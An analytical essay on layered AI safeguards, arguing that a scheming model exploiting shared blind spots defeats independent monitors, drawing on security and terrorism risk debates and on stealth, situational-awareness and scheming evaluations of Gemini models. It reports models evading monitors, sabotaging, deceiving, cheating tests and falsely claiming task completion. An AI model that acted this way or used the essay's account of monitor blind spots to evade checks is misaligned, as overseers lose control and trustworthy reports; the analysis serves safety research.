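Writers on AI safety often describe the danger of joint failure as correlation. Dung and Mai use the word for techniques that fail under the same conditions, when nobody is choosing among those conditions. *Safety Cases* (2024), which separates correlated from uncorrelated infractions, includes an adversary among its sources of correlation, namely an agent that finds a strategy for fooling all its watchdogs. OscarD writes that defence in depth relies heavily on defences "being uncorrelated against an intelligent adversary". If correlation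 means covariance, selection does not necessarily make the safeguards correlated with each other, although these adversarial uses of the word could suggest that it does.

In the example, the covariance between A and B is zero both when the model acts at random and when it selects perfectly. Under perfect selection, each safeguard misses every act, so the joint miss rate and the product of the individual miss rates are both 1. More generally, if the model always picks the same situation x, the joint miss rate is θ_A(x) θ_B(x), which is the product of the two miss rates among its acts, so the covariance is again zero. When misses are certain, the correlation coefficient is undefined because the outcomes don't vary. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had a similar problem with blocks instead of misses, because one of its defences blocked 96% of attacks and so its outcomes almost never varied.

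Between these extremes the covariance is positive. The figures below assume that the model flags 90% of shared blind spots except in the first and last rows, and that its wrong flags are spread evenly over the other situations:

| How the model chooses | A misses | Both miss | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 5% | 23% | 15% | +0.10 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 91% | 90% | +0.07 |
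| Perfect selection | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The covariance rises and then falls again as the model improves. A developer who treated growing correlation as the warning sign of selection would be reassured just as the danger peaked. (The developer would struggle to measure it anyway, since the acts that both safeguards miss are the ones nobody sees.)

Measurements fit the idea that covariance comes from mixing different situations. Yang describes an earlier study of a seven-layer jailbreak defence in which misses were positively associated in all fifteen pairs of layers it could measure. Among attacks of similar difficulty, nearly all the associations between layers of different kinds disappeared. An adversary that always picks the same situation removes the mixing, and with it the covariance, without making the safeguards any better.

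Selection changes the relation between each safeguard's misses and the decision to act. When the model acts at random, A misses in 10% of the situations where the model acts and would have missed in 10% of those where it doesn't. When the model selects perfectly, A misses in all the situations where the model acts, but would have missed in only 900 of the other 9,900, or about 9%. The same is true of B. The decision to act therefore works as a common cause, turning A's weakness and B's weakness into actual misses at the same moment. Unlike a power cut, it doesn't disable either safeguard. The blind spots were already there, but did no harm until there was something to miss.

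OscarD's condition is therefore better stated as a requirement that the layers share no blind spot the adversary can find and use, rather than that they be "uncorrelated".

### Where the argument fails

A and B may have no shared blind spot. Suppose A alone would miss in 1,000 of the 10,000 situations, B alone in another 1,000, and neither in the remaining 8,000. Each safeguard still misses 10% of the time, but at least one catches the model wherever it acts. This protection depends only on the misses not overlapping, so it would be just as complete if each safeguard missed in 40% of situations, provided they were different situations.

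Showing that two safeguards share no blind spots is much harder than showing that they share few. If one situation in a thousand is a shared blind spot, a developer who tests 1,000 random situations still has a 37% chance of finding none. A weaker result may be easier to establish but still useful. If each safeguard has at least an even chance of catching an act in every situation, and their random misses are independent within each situation, the model has at most a 25% chance of evading both, whichever situation it chooses.

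The model may also be unable to recognise a shared blind spot. In the formula, q then equals w, and the model succeeds 1% of the time, the same as if it acted at random. How well actual models can recognise shared blind spots is an empirical question.

Finally, the example assumed that the model could do harm in every situation. Suppose instead that only 200 of the 10,000 offer a chance to do serious harm, and that these are unrelated to where the safeguards are weak. On average, only two of them will be shared blind spots, and a perfect selector will wait about 5,000 situations for its chance instead of 100. If the developer can limit what the model can do so that it has no opportunity for serious harm in a shared blind spot, that chance will never come. But shared blind spots could also be more common where the model can do the most damage. For example, an emergency in which staff give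 the model unusual powers may also be one that nobody designed the safeguards for.

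## Whether probability models can describe deliberate attacks

The formula for a selecting model still includes a(x), the probability that the model acts in situation x. To estimate joint misses, a developer has to make some assumption about a(x). Whether anyone can sensibly do that for an agent that makes its own decisions is an old dispute. Analysts of computer security and terrorism had it before AI researchers did, and many of their examples apply to AI safeguards with little change.

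### What "deliberate" leaves uncertain

Littlewood and Strigini, who defend the use of probability models, had met a similar objection in software engineering twenty years earlier. Critics said that software failures were "systematic" and so could not be modelled with probability, because a program with a bug fails every time it gets the input that triggers the bug. But the person running the program doesn't know which bugs it has or which inputs will come next, and so can't say whether the next run will fail. "Systematic" describes the mechanism that turns a bug into a failure, while the failure process, the series of failures that person sees over time, is still uncertain.

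Probability models can describe deliberate attacks because the attacker and the system's owner are both uncertain. Attackers know what they are doing but are unsure about the system. The owner knows more about the system, but not when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take. To the owner, new kinds of break-in arrive unpredictably, so it makes sense to ask for the average time until the first one. Nobody can measure that average by rerunning the same history a thousand times. The probability therefore has to express how strongly someone believes something, which is the Bayesian reading, rather than how often it happens in a long series of trials.

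Littlewood and Strigini also ask what people who reject probability mean when they call a system "sufficiently secure". The question is hard to avoid, because a developer who deploys a model behind two monitors has judged a joint miss unlikely enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a number.

They expect probability to provide mostly comparisons, such as showing that one design beats another over a wide range of assumptions, and arguments set out clearly enough for other people to criticise. They don't promise accurate numbers. They think statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government, though forecasts of vandalism by large crowds, which produces plenty of data, may be decent.

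The word "new" matters in their account because intruders who have found a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. Later break-ins therefore follow a different pattern from the first. But a joint miss may go unnoticed, so a scheming model could keep using the same blind spot.

They also warn against asking in general whether redundancy works against attackers. One of their examples is the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns Internet names into addresses. Fires and floods at 13 distant sites are close to independent. An attacker who must guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. But if all 13 run software with the same back door, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini later modelled an adversary's effort directly in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded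 Systems*.

### Choosing two intrusion detectors

In Littlewood and Strigini's main worked example, an owner wants to run two intrusion detectors and treat an alarm from either as a sign of attack. The two best detectors may miss the same attacks, so instead of buying those, the owner could list the attacks that each pair covers and buy the pair with the longest list. This method doesn't account for detectors that catch a given attack only some of the time.

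The covariance formula covers this case, with attacks in place of situations, but nobody can know a detector's miss chance for every possible attack in full detail. Hence their advice to measure misses by type of attack. If at least one of the two detectors has about the same miss chance for every attack of a given type, the covariance within that type is zero. The formula then becomes:

P(both miss) = Σ P(type i) × (A's miss rate for type i) × (B's miss rate for type i)

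An invented example with two equally common types of attack shows why the types matter:

| Detector | Misses password attacks | Misses software exploits | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| B | 6% | 32% | 19% |
| C | 40% | 4% | 22% |

Detectors A and B are the best two individually, but together they miss 4.9% of attacks. A and C together miss only 1.4%, although C is the worst of the three.

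The rates by type also help when attackers change their habits. If every attack became a software exploit, A and B would both miss 9.6% of them, while A and C would both miss 1.2%. If every attack were on passwords, A and C would both miss 1.6%. A and C therefore stay below 2% whatever the mix of types, which the owner could not learn from the overall miss rates alone. An attacker who can also choose within a type may do better. Littlewood and Strigini want the types to be narrow and to include the conditions of use, so an exploit that arrives when the network is busy would count as a different type from the same exploit on a quiet night. They complain that the few published tests of detectors mostly reported averages, and that even a test with eight categories may have been too coarse.

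### Probabilities for terrorists

The dispute over terrorism began in 2006, when the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk of bioterrorism with event trees, diagrams that branch at each step of a possible attack and give each branch a probability. In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a review committee objected that the department had modelled terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on how much damage the attack would do. The committee wanted the department to add models in which terrorists look at the defences and then pick the attack that best serves their aims.

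Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of attack probabilities. They start from a common formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

They agree that the first factor is the hardest to estimate. They treat it as an intelligence analyst's belief about what a terrorist might do, given the information available. Analysts may struggle to give an absolute figure, but they can often say which of two attacks is more likely, for instance by comparing how difficult each would be to carry out.

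Critics said that intelligence is too patchy for such estimates. Ezell and colleagues reply that governments already act on the same intelligence when it is expressed in words, which can hide large disagreements. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When State Department staff asked what odds this meant, Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the others who had worked on the estimate, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

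Critics also said that terrorists adapt. Ezell and colleagues propose that analysts estimate baseline probabilities from the present defences and what they know of terrorists' motives and abilities, then estimate them again when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between this and the way an engineer's estimate depends on what the engineer knows about a machine. But they are cautious about the new estimates, because it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. They would therefore show decision makers the revised risks beside the baseline instead of replacing it.

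That caution is a fair criticism of the committee, whose models assume that terrorists always make the choice that serves them best. Real terrorists may be ignorant or incompetent. A developer who assumes that a scheming model selects perfectly could be as wrong as one who assumes that it acts at random, but in the opposite direction.

### Attackers who read the estimate, and attackers who wait

Brown and Cox (2011) disputed the "no fundamental difference" claim with a series of small examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the terrorists find out the ranking. They avoid the top two, since the defenders may be ready for those, and the bottom two, which may be too unlikely to work, so they carry out the one in the middle. Because the terrorists respond to the ranking, the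 two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening, whatever order the experts choose.

A ranking of likely attacks can also be self-fulfilling. If terrorists have no idea which attack would work and copy the defenders' top choice, the experts will always be right, even if they ranked the attacks at random. Storms don't respond to forecasts in either of these ways, but a scheming model might if it had read its developer's list of the most likely ways around the monitors.

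Another example involves no leak. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when it reaches some threshold, which is higher for a more patient attacker. Brown and Cox point out that "P(success, given an attack)" then has no definite value until someone specifies the threshold. If the daily chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, an attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. Against the same defences, one who waits for a day with at least a 90% chance succeeds 95% of the time and strikes, on average, on the tenth day. The scheming model that waited for its most confident judgements also accepted a delay in return for a higher chance of success.

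A supporter of probability models can treat the threshold as another unknown and assign probabilities to its possible values. Brown and Cox do not object to this. They say analysts can model what an attacker will learn and do, for example with decision trees, and they criticize estimates that omit this.

### Guarding one target or two

Brown and Cox give an example with two targets, A and B. Both sides know at the start that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. The attacker can make only one attack and wants it to succeed. A successful attack on an unguarded target kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, reducing deaths there to 100,000, or split it, reducing deaths at either target to 200,000.

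Since B is the better bet for the attacker, a conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and guards B alone. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it wouldn't, and the attacker tries A, which succeeds three times in ten. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

Guard B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

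Split the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting is better because the attacker knows more than the defender when choosing a target. This is true even though the defender's probabilities for the two targets were correct and the attacker hasn't read the defender's analysis or reacted to the defences.

If the attacker can learn little, guarding B is right after all. Brown and Cox give a case in which research moves B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35. The attacker then picks B whatever the research finds. They also consider an attacker who can find out for certain about both targets and who chooses A if both attacks would work. Expected deaths in the three cases follow from their figures:

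| What the attacker can find out | Guard B only | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to change the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's original estimates, 0.3 and 0.6, are the same in every row. If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Splitting the defence results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with up to 342,000 for guarding B. But against an attacker who can learn little, splitting doubles the expected deaths.

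Brown and Cox call the last row, where the attacker can check both targets, the lowest-risk case for the defender, because only there might the attacker decide not to attack. That seems wrong on their own numbers. An attacker who can check both targets attacks 72% of the time and always succeeds. One who can check only B always attacks and succeeds 72% of the time, and one who can check neither always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. Being able to check both targets rather than only B prevents only failed attacks, which did no harm anyway. Similarly, a model that rarely attempts an attack may have become safer, or better at recognising attempts that would fail.

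### What past attacks can hide

A defender might hope to avoid these problems by relying on data. Brown and Cox invent a record of about 2,100 past attacks to show how this can go wrong. It covers two types of attack and two groups of attackers, but the defender sees only the bottom row:

| | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
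| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as often as type A for either group of attackers. Type A looks four times as dangerous in the overall record only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. Records of what AI models have got past their monitors could mislead a developer in the same way if more capable models tended to try different things from weaker ones.

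In a published exchange, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods tried on toy examples would scale up to real terrorism risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Both answers are correct, but they don't resolve Ezell's objection about scale, because a counterexample to the old method is no evidence that the new one works with thousands of targets.

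### Different defences for chance and for adversaries

How a defender should spend money also depends on whether the threat is chance or an adversary. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the best way to divide a limited budget among several sites when each unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites if the threat is an adversary. Both strategies differ from the common practice of dividing the budget proportionally.

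An example with invented numbers shows why the best defense against chance can differ from the best defense against an adversary. An event would do 100 units of damage at site 1 or 80 at site 2. The defender has 12 units of budget, and each unit cuts the damage at one site by 5. If chance strikes site 1 with probability 80% and site 2 with probability 20%, the defender should spend everything on site 1. This reduces the damage there to 40 and the expected damage to 48. But an adversary would then attack site 2 and do 80 units of damage. Spending 8 units on site 1 and 4 on site 2 reduces the damage at each to 60, so the adversary can do no more than that. Against chance, this plan is worse than the first because its expected damage is 60 instead of 48.

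For AI safeguards, the sites correspond to situations. A developer should improve the safeguards where mistakes are common or costly if the concern is ordinary mistakes, but where a harmful act would most easily get through if the concern is a scheming model.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) compares the two approaches on an illustrative bioterrorism problem. In its model, the defender prepares, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still affects outcomes such as whether the attack works and whether anyone detects it. In a Newswise release about the study, *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can give a different ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk.

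An event tree can understate the risk of a deliberate attack and rank threats in the wrong order. Suppose terrorists could use a pathogen in two ways, one killing 1,000 people and the other 100,000, and analysts give the deadlier way a 10% chance. An event tree averages the two and gets 10,900 deaths. If the terrorists can choose freely and want as many deaths as possible, the right figure is 100,000, which is what an adversary model gives because it assumes the worst choice. A second pathogen that would kill 20,000 people however they used it ranks above the first in the event tree and below it in the adversary model. An average can't exceed a maximum, so with the same options and consequences the event tree can never give the higher figure. The National Academies committee accepted that assuming the worst choice is very conservative, since terrorists who want something other than the most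 deaths will do less damage than the model predicts.

Parnell and colleagues still see a role for probability in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and what an attack would cost. Similarly, a developer can still test safeguards A and B to estimate θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), their chances of a miss in a given situation x. Probability is a problem only for describing which situation the model chooses.

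### A fixed distribution or a chosen one

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, write that an analyst can treat terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as decisions by the attacker. In these terms, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox use probabilities in every example, and the 0.6 in the two-target case is as much a statement of belief as anything in Ezell and colleagues. Ezell and colleagues, in turn, accept that terrorists adapt. The two sides still disagree somewhat about belief, because Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can always settle on a single attack probability and would sometimes work with a range. But neither side denies that a defender can be uncertain about a deliberate act and use probabilities to reason about it.

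The papers disagree about whether an analyst can treat the distribution of attacks as fixed during a calculation. Ezell and colleagues fix it at a baseline and revise it later. Brown and Cox argue that the distribution depends on what the attacker will know at the time of the attack, so the baseline may already be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini lend support to both sides, because their formula needs a probability for each type of attack, yet they concede that attackers control the mix of attacks. Their defence of probability still holds, but a joint miss rate measured on one mix is reliable only if attackers keep to that mix.

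*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume each side knows what the other wants and believes. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and knowledge, then uses them to calculate how likely each attack is instead of assuming those likelihoods from the start.

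A developer could do a simple version of this for the two independent safeguards that both miss in 1% of situations. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that a model's next harmful act will come at random and gives a 5% chance to perfect selection. The chance that the act gets past both safeguards is then:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

The total miss rate is about 6%, and five of those six percentage points come from the model selecting attacks that exploit shared blind spots. Adding a third independent safeguard that misses 10% of the time would lower the total only to about 5.1%, as long as some shared blind spots remained for the model to find. The calculation is valid probability, but its most important figure, the 5%, can't come from measuring miss rates because it depends on what the model can find out about its safeguards.

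## What a model needs to find shared blind spots, and what tests reveal

For the two independent safeguards, most of the risk came from a 5% chance that the model selects perfectly. Nobody can measure that chance directly, but a developer can work out what a selecting model would need and test for some of it. The model would need:

- a hidden aim, because a model with nothing to hide has no use for a blind spot;
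- knowledge of the safeguards, or a way to find out what they miss;
- the ability to tell situations apart, so that it knows when it is in a blind spot;
- restraint in every other situation;
- consistency, so that all its copies follow the same rule.

A hidden aim is an inclination, meaning something the model tends to pursue when nobody asks it to. Knowing the safeguards and telling situations apart are abilities, while restraint and consistency require both inclination and ability. Researchers test ability by instructing a model to scheme and measuring how well it does. They test inclination by giving the model an opportunity to scheme without instructing it to. A good result on one kind of test is little evidence of a good result on the other, since a model may be capable of scheming but have no tendency to do it, or may tend to scheme but get caught every time.

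### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, describe sixteen tests of ability that they built at Google DeepMind. Five are tests of stealth. In most of these the model has an official task and a secret one, while an automated monitor watches its actions but can't see its written reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier:

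| Stealth challenge | What the model has to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Make a user miss a meeting and remove the evidence | 65 points of 100 | 76 points |
| Decision sabotage | Steer someone into hiring the weaker candidate without raising suspicion | 45% | 32% |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break rules to close more support tickets, despite occasional checks | 49% of the maximum | About the same |
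| Classifier evasion | Slip secret information past an imperfect monitor that reads every email | 16% | 56% |
| Oversight pattern | Slip it past a perfect monitor that reads only some emails | 35% | About the same |

A model passes a challenge if it beats the better half of the people who tried it. A pass is bad news for the developer. No model passed more than two challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed decision sabotage and oversight pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed strategic rule breaking, which every other model failed. The human scores are rough because as few as five people attempted some of the challenges.

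The Oversight pattern test comes closest to adversarial selection. The monitor never misses the secret information in an email it scans, but it scans only emails to certain domains or with certain subjects. A model can succeed only by working out which emails the monitor doesn't scan. Models and people often began by trying to disguise the information, which can't work. In its successful runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped that approach after repeated failures and systematically tested how the monitor worked.

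So at least one model could learn a safeguard's blind spot from scratch about a third of the time. But it learned from failures, and in real use it might not get another try after the first one. An audit weeks later gives it no feedback. A model might not need to probe the safeguards if it already knew about them from its training data, but Phuong and colleagues focused on whether models can use such facts and look for new ones, not on how many they know.

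The other eleven challenges test situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. The model works as an agent on a simulated Linux computer and gets a goal that its own settings block. Nobody tells it about the block. In one challenge, the settings cut its outputs off too early to finish the task. In another, a person has to approve its work every few steps, and it can reach the goal only by making those reviews less frequent. (That is tampering with a safeguard rather than choosing a moment, but it takes some of the same awareness.)

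A model passes a test if it succeeds in at least 10 of 50 attempts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, passed three of the eleven tests, and there were four that no model solved even once. Success rates rose sharply when the researchers told the models about the relevant settings. The models could mostly remove the block once they knew of it, and had failed because they didn't notice it. A selecting model would also have to notice things that nobody points out.

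Phuong and colleagues use the results in a safety case. They argue that a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a very skilled human saboteur to cause severe harm by scheming, since ordinary workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people. The case holds as long as the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth challenges or fewer than nine of the eleven awareness challenges. They concede that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that they took no measures against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a failed test can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that chose not to act on it.

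### How newer models do

Later models have improved at situational awareness but hardly at stealth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges, no more than the best earlier model, and one of four stealth challenges. It did much worse than the 2.5 models on the oversight pattern challenge.

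Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model succeeded almost every time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. One of these was the challenge about making human reviews less frequent, on which the best earlier success rate in Phuong and colleagues' tests was 15%. The new model's results on the remaining challenges were inconsistent. If it could still solve the three that Gemini 3 Pro had solved, its total would be six, three short of the threshold. Its stealth was about the same as before.

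Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, reports the same pattern, with stealth similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's and stronger situational awareness. The model could tell when it was in a testing environment but couldn't get around the restrictions there. It did not reach the company's "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such levels mark the point where a model could do significant but not yet severe harm. Google DeepMind has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

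The safety case requires only that a model lack either awareness or stealth. As awareness rises, the case depends increasingly on models lacking stealth. The evidence on stealth consists of five challenges and a few dozen human attempts. Stealth has stayed flat through several generations of models, which is somewhat reassuring, but the challenges do not distinguish well between a lack of skill and a lack of effort.

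### What models do without instructions

Tests of inclination have found misbehaviour, most of it occasional. Outside testers who examined an early version of Gemini 3 Pro found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception, but only in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that users might run into it in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That judgement will no longer hold if models gain those abilities and keep the inclination to deceive.

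*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage their work. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the automated auditor running the scenarios was set up to provoke them. Gemini 3 models produced noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.

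The researchers often supplied the aims. In one coding test described in the post, a model reviews changes that include an upgrade to the software that detects scheming, and it could find an excuse to undo the upgrade. To simulate a misaligned model, the researchers added prompts that gave it a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much a supplied aim matters. They built 400 scenarios, each with a harmless short-term task, and varied whether the model had a long-term goal, how much pressure it was under, how many hints it got, and who was watching. An explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most, and hints helped the models turn scheming thoughts into covert acts. Some scheming remained with all four factors switched off, but this doesn't show how often models scheme in ordinary use, because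 the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in a trial run with a goal and a hint.

Misbehaviour can look more purposeful than it is. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by AI agents, an automated judge flagged Gemini models at high rates, but when the researchers read the flagged behaviour, they found that some of it was plain error. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see a queue of upcoming tasks, took this as permission to start on them, and guessed what they required from their names. That mistake involves no hidden aim. Other behaviour in the study, such as setting root passwords and abandoning the assigned work, is harder to excuse, but neither requires a long-term plan.

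In these studies, models pursued a hidden aim when someone supplied one, and sometimes deceived or sabotaged when nobody did. The studies don't show a model keeping a hidden aim of its own from one conversation to the next. Balesni and colleagues thought such a lasting aim would probably have to be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and every copy shares. They also expected the most worrying schemers to be able to reason without writing anything down, since a plan in readable text is much easier to catch.

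### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is the best-documented part of telling situations apart. When Google DeepMind read transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro, it found some in which the model clearly knew its environment was artificial. In a challenge about making a user miss a meeting, the model noticed that an email it had just sent at six in the morning was timestamped eight o'clock. It guessed that this was a flaw in the simulation and carried on without mentioning it. In another challenge, it wondered whether the reviewer was a language model that it could manipulate with a prompt. Google DeepMind checked for sandbagging, both automatically and by hand, and found none.

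These examples come from what the model wrote, so they give only a lower bound on its awareness. Ruan and colleagues found covert actions with no sign of scheming in the written reasoning, and awareness could also go unwritten.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that a Gemini model usually acts more safely when it recognises an evaluation, but sometimes misbehaves instead. The 2–3% rate may therefore understate the rate in real use. If a model recognised half of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, a measured rate of 2–3% would mean a rate of 4–6% in the scenarios it took to be real.

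To know whether a model can tell tests from real use, a developer has to know how often it mistakes real use for a test, as well as how often it recognises tests. A model that took every situation for a test would recognise every test, but it would be harmless if it behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested. Google DeepMind's accounts of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash don't report how often those models mistake real use for a test.

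Finding a shared blind spot is harder still. Most of what a deployed model sees is real use, and most of that may be well guarded. When blind spots are rare, a model that mistakes even a small share of guarded cases for blind spots will fail in most of its attempts, and none of these tests measures how often it makes that mistake. Researchers have simulated the consequences, however. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding that measured safety falls substantially when attackers choose the best time to act.

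### Restraint, and consistency across copies

A selecting model has to pass up nearly every chance it gets. The models that Phuong and colleagues tested were poor at this. In their strategic rule breaking test, a model works through support tickets and can save time by skipping steps, but it risks a penalty if an occasional check catches it. A simple program that never broke a rule scored about as well as the best models. The models did break rules, but inefficiency and penalties offset their gains.

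Gemini 3 Pro came closer to restraint in the classifier evasion challenge. The monitor had already flagged two of its emails, and a third flag would have stopped it. The model considered giving up its secret goal to finish the ordinary tasks, then decided that the instructions made the secret goal too important and tried again. A patient schemer would have waited, but the prompt told the model to reach its goal at all costs, so the test gave it little opportunity to show patience.

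Monitoring does not reliably reduce scheming. In *SchemeArena*, several models with private weights schemed more when a monitor watched only their actions than when nothing watched them. Ruan and colleagues suggest that partial oversight may act as one more constraint to plan around. That fits a model that is trying to hide, but a model that chose its opportunities carefully would scheme less when watched.

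To go undetected, a scheming model needs every copy to refrain from acting where a safeguard will catch it. If 1,000 copies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping up, the chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 copies, it is less than one in 20,000. Current models are far less consistent than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the gap in the email monitor in 35% of its attempts at the same kind of problem. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect results on three challenges show that models can quickly become consistent on a particular task.

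A slip helps the developer only if someone recognises it. *SysAdmin* needed a close reading of transcripts to establish that apparent power-seeking was error. A developer who has seen many such errors could easily dismiss a real slip as another error.

### Selection by training

Harmful behaviour can be concentrated in blind spots even if no model intends it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. Developers train such agents on human feedback, which rewards work that looks right to reviewers. Where reviewers' judgement is flawed, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch.

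Suppose that a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and each round of training removes whatever they catch:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers would miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 180 | 18% |
| After one round | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 9 | 81 | 74 | 82% |

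Training has helped somewhat, since reviewers now miss 74 errors instead of 180. But the number they catch has fallen much more, from 820 to 16. A developer who judges progress by caught errors will think the model has improved about fiftyfold, when missed errors have fallen by only three-fifths. A developer who still assumes the original 18% miss rate will estimate that reviewers are missing only three or four errors.

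The same process can act on a pair of safeguards. In the example of two independent safeguards that both miss in 100 of 10,000 situations, a model might start with a harmful habit that appears in all 10,000. If training removed the habit wherever either safeguard caught it, the habit would survive only in the 100 shared blind spots. The joint miss rate would rise from 1% to 100%, as it does for a perfect selector, even if the model didn't know the safeguards existed.

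A habit left over from training differs from scheming in two ways. First, the number of harmful acts that get through is still 100, because training has only removed the others, and those 100 aren't concentrated where they do the most damage. A schemer could save its acts for the most damaging blind spots. Second, training rarely changes behavior in one situation at a time, so a model that learns to stop a habit where reviewers can see it may also stop it in the blind spots. The danger is that it learns to stop only where reviewers can see it.

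Bowkis and colleagues report signs that current models pick up some such lessons. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Developers can often catch this behaviour easily today, but the concern is what remains after they have trained away the part they caught.

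In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that we can rely on this when judging whether an advanced model is safe, because the correction might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and the model never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. Srivastava's 2,996 tests come from the same calculation, working from the rate to the number of trials.

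A small number of trials gives only a loose upper limit on a model's success rate. None of the models that Phuong and colleagues ran 50 times on the missed-meeting challenge fully succeeded, but the researchers estimate that this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%.

The limit applies to later use only if later situations resemble the trials. Evaluation awareness breaks that resemblance even when the scenarios are realistic in every respect but one. Imagine a model that always behaves well in a trial it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only the unrecognised trials carry information, so if it recognises a share r of them, the limit becomes about 3/[n(1 − r)]:

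| Share of 3,000 trials recognised | Trials that count | Upper limit on misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

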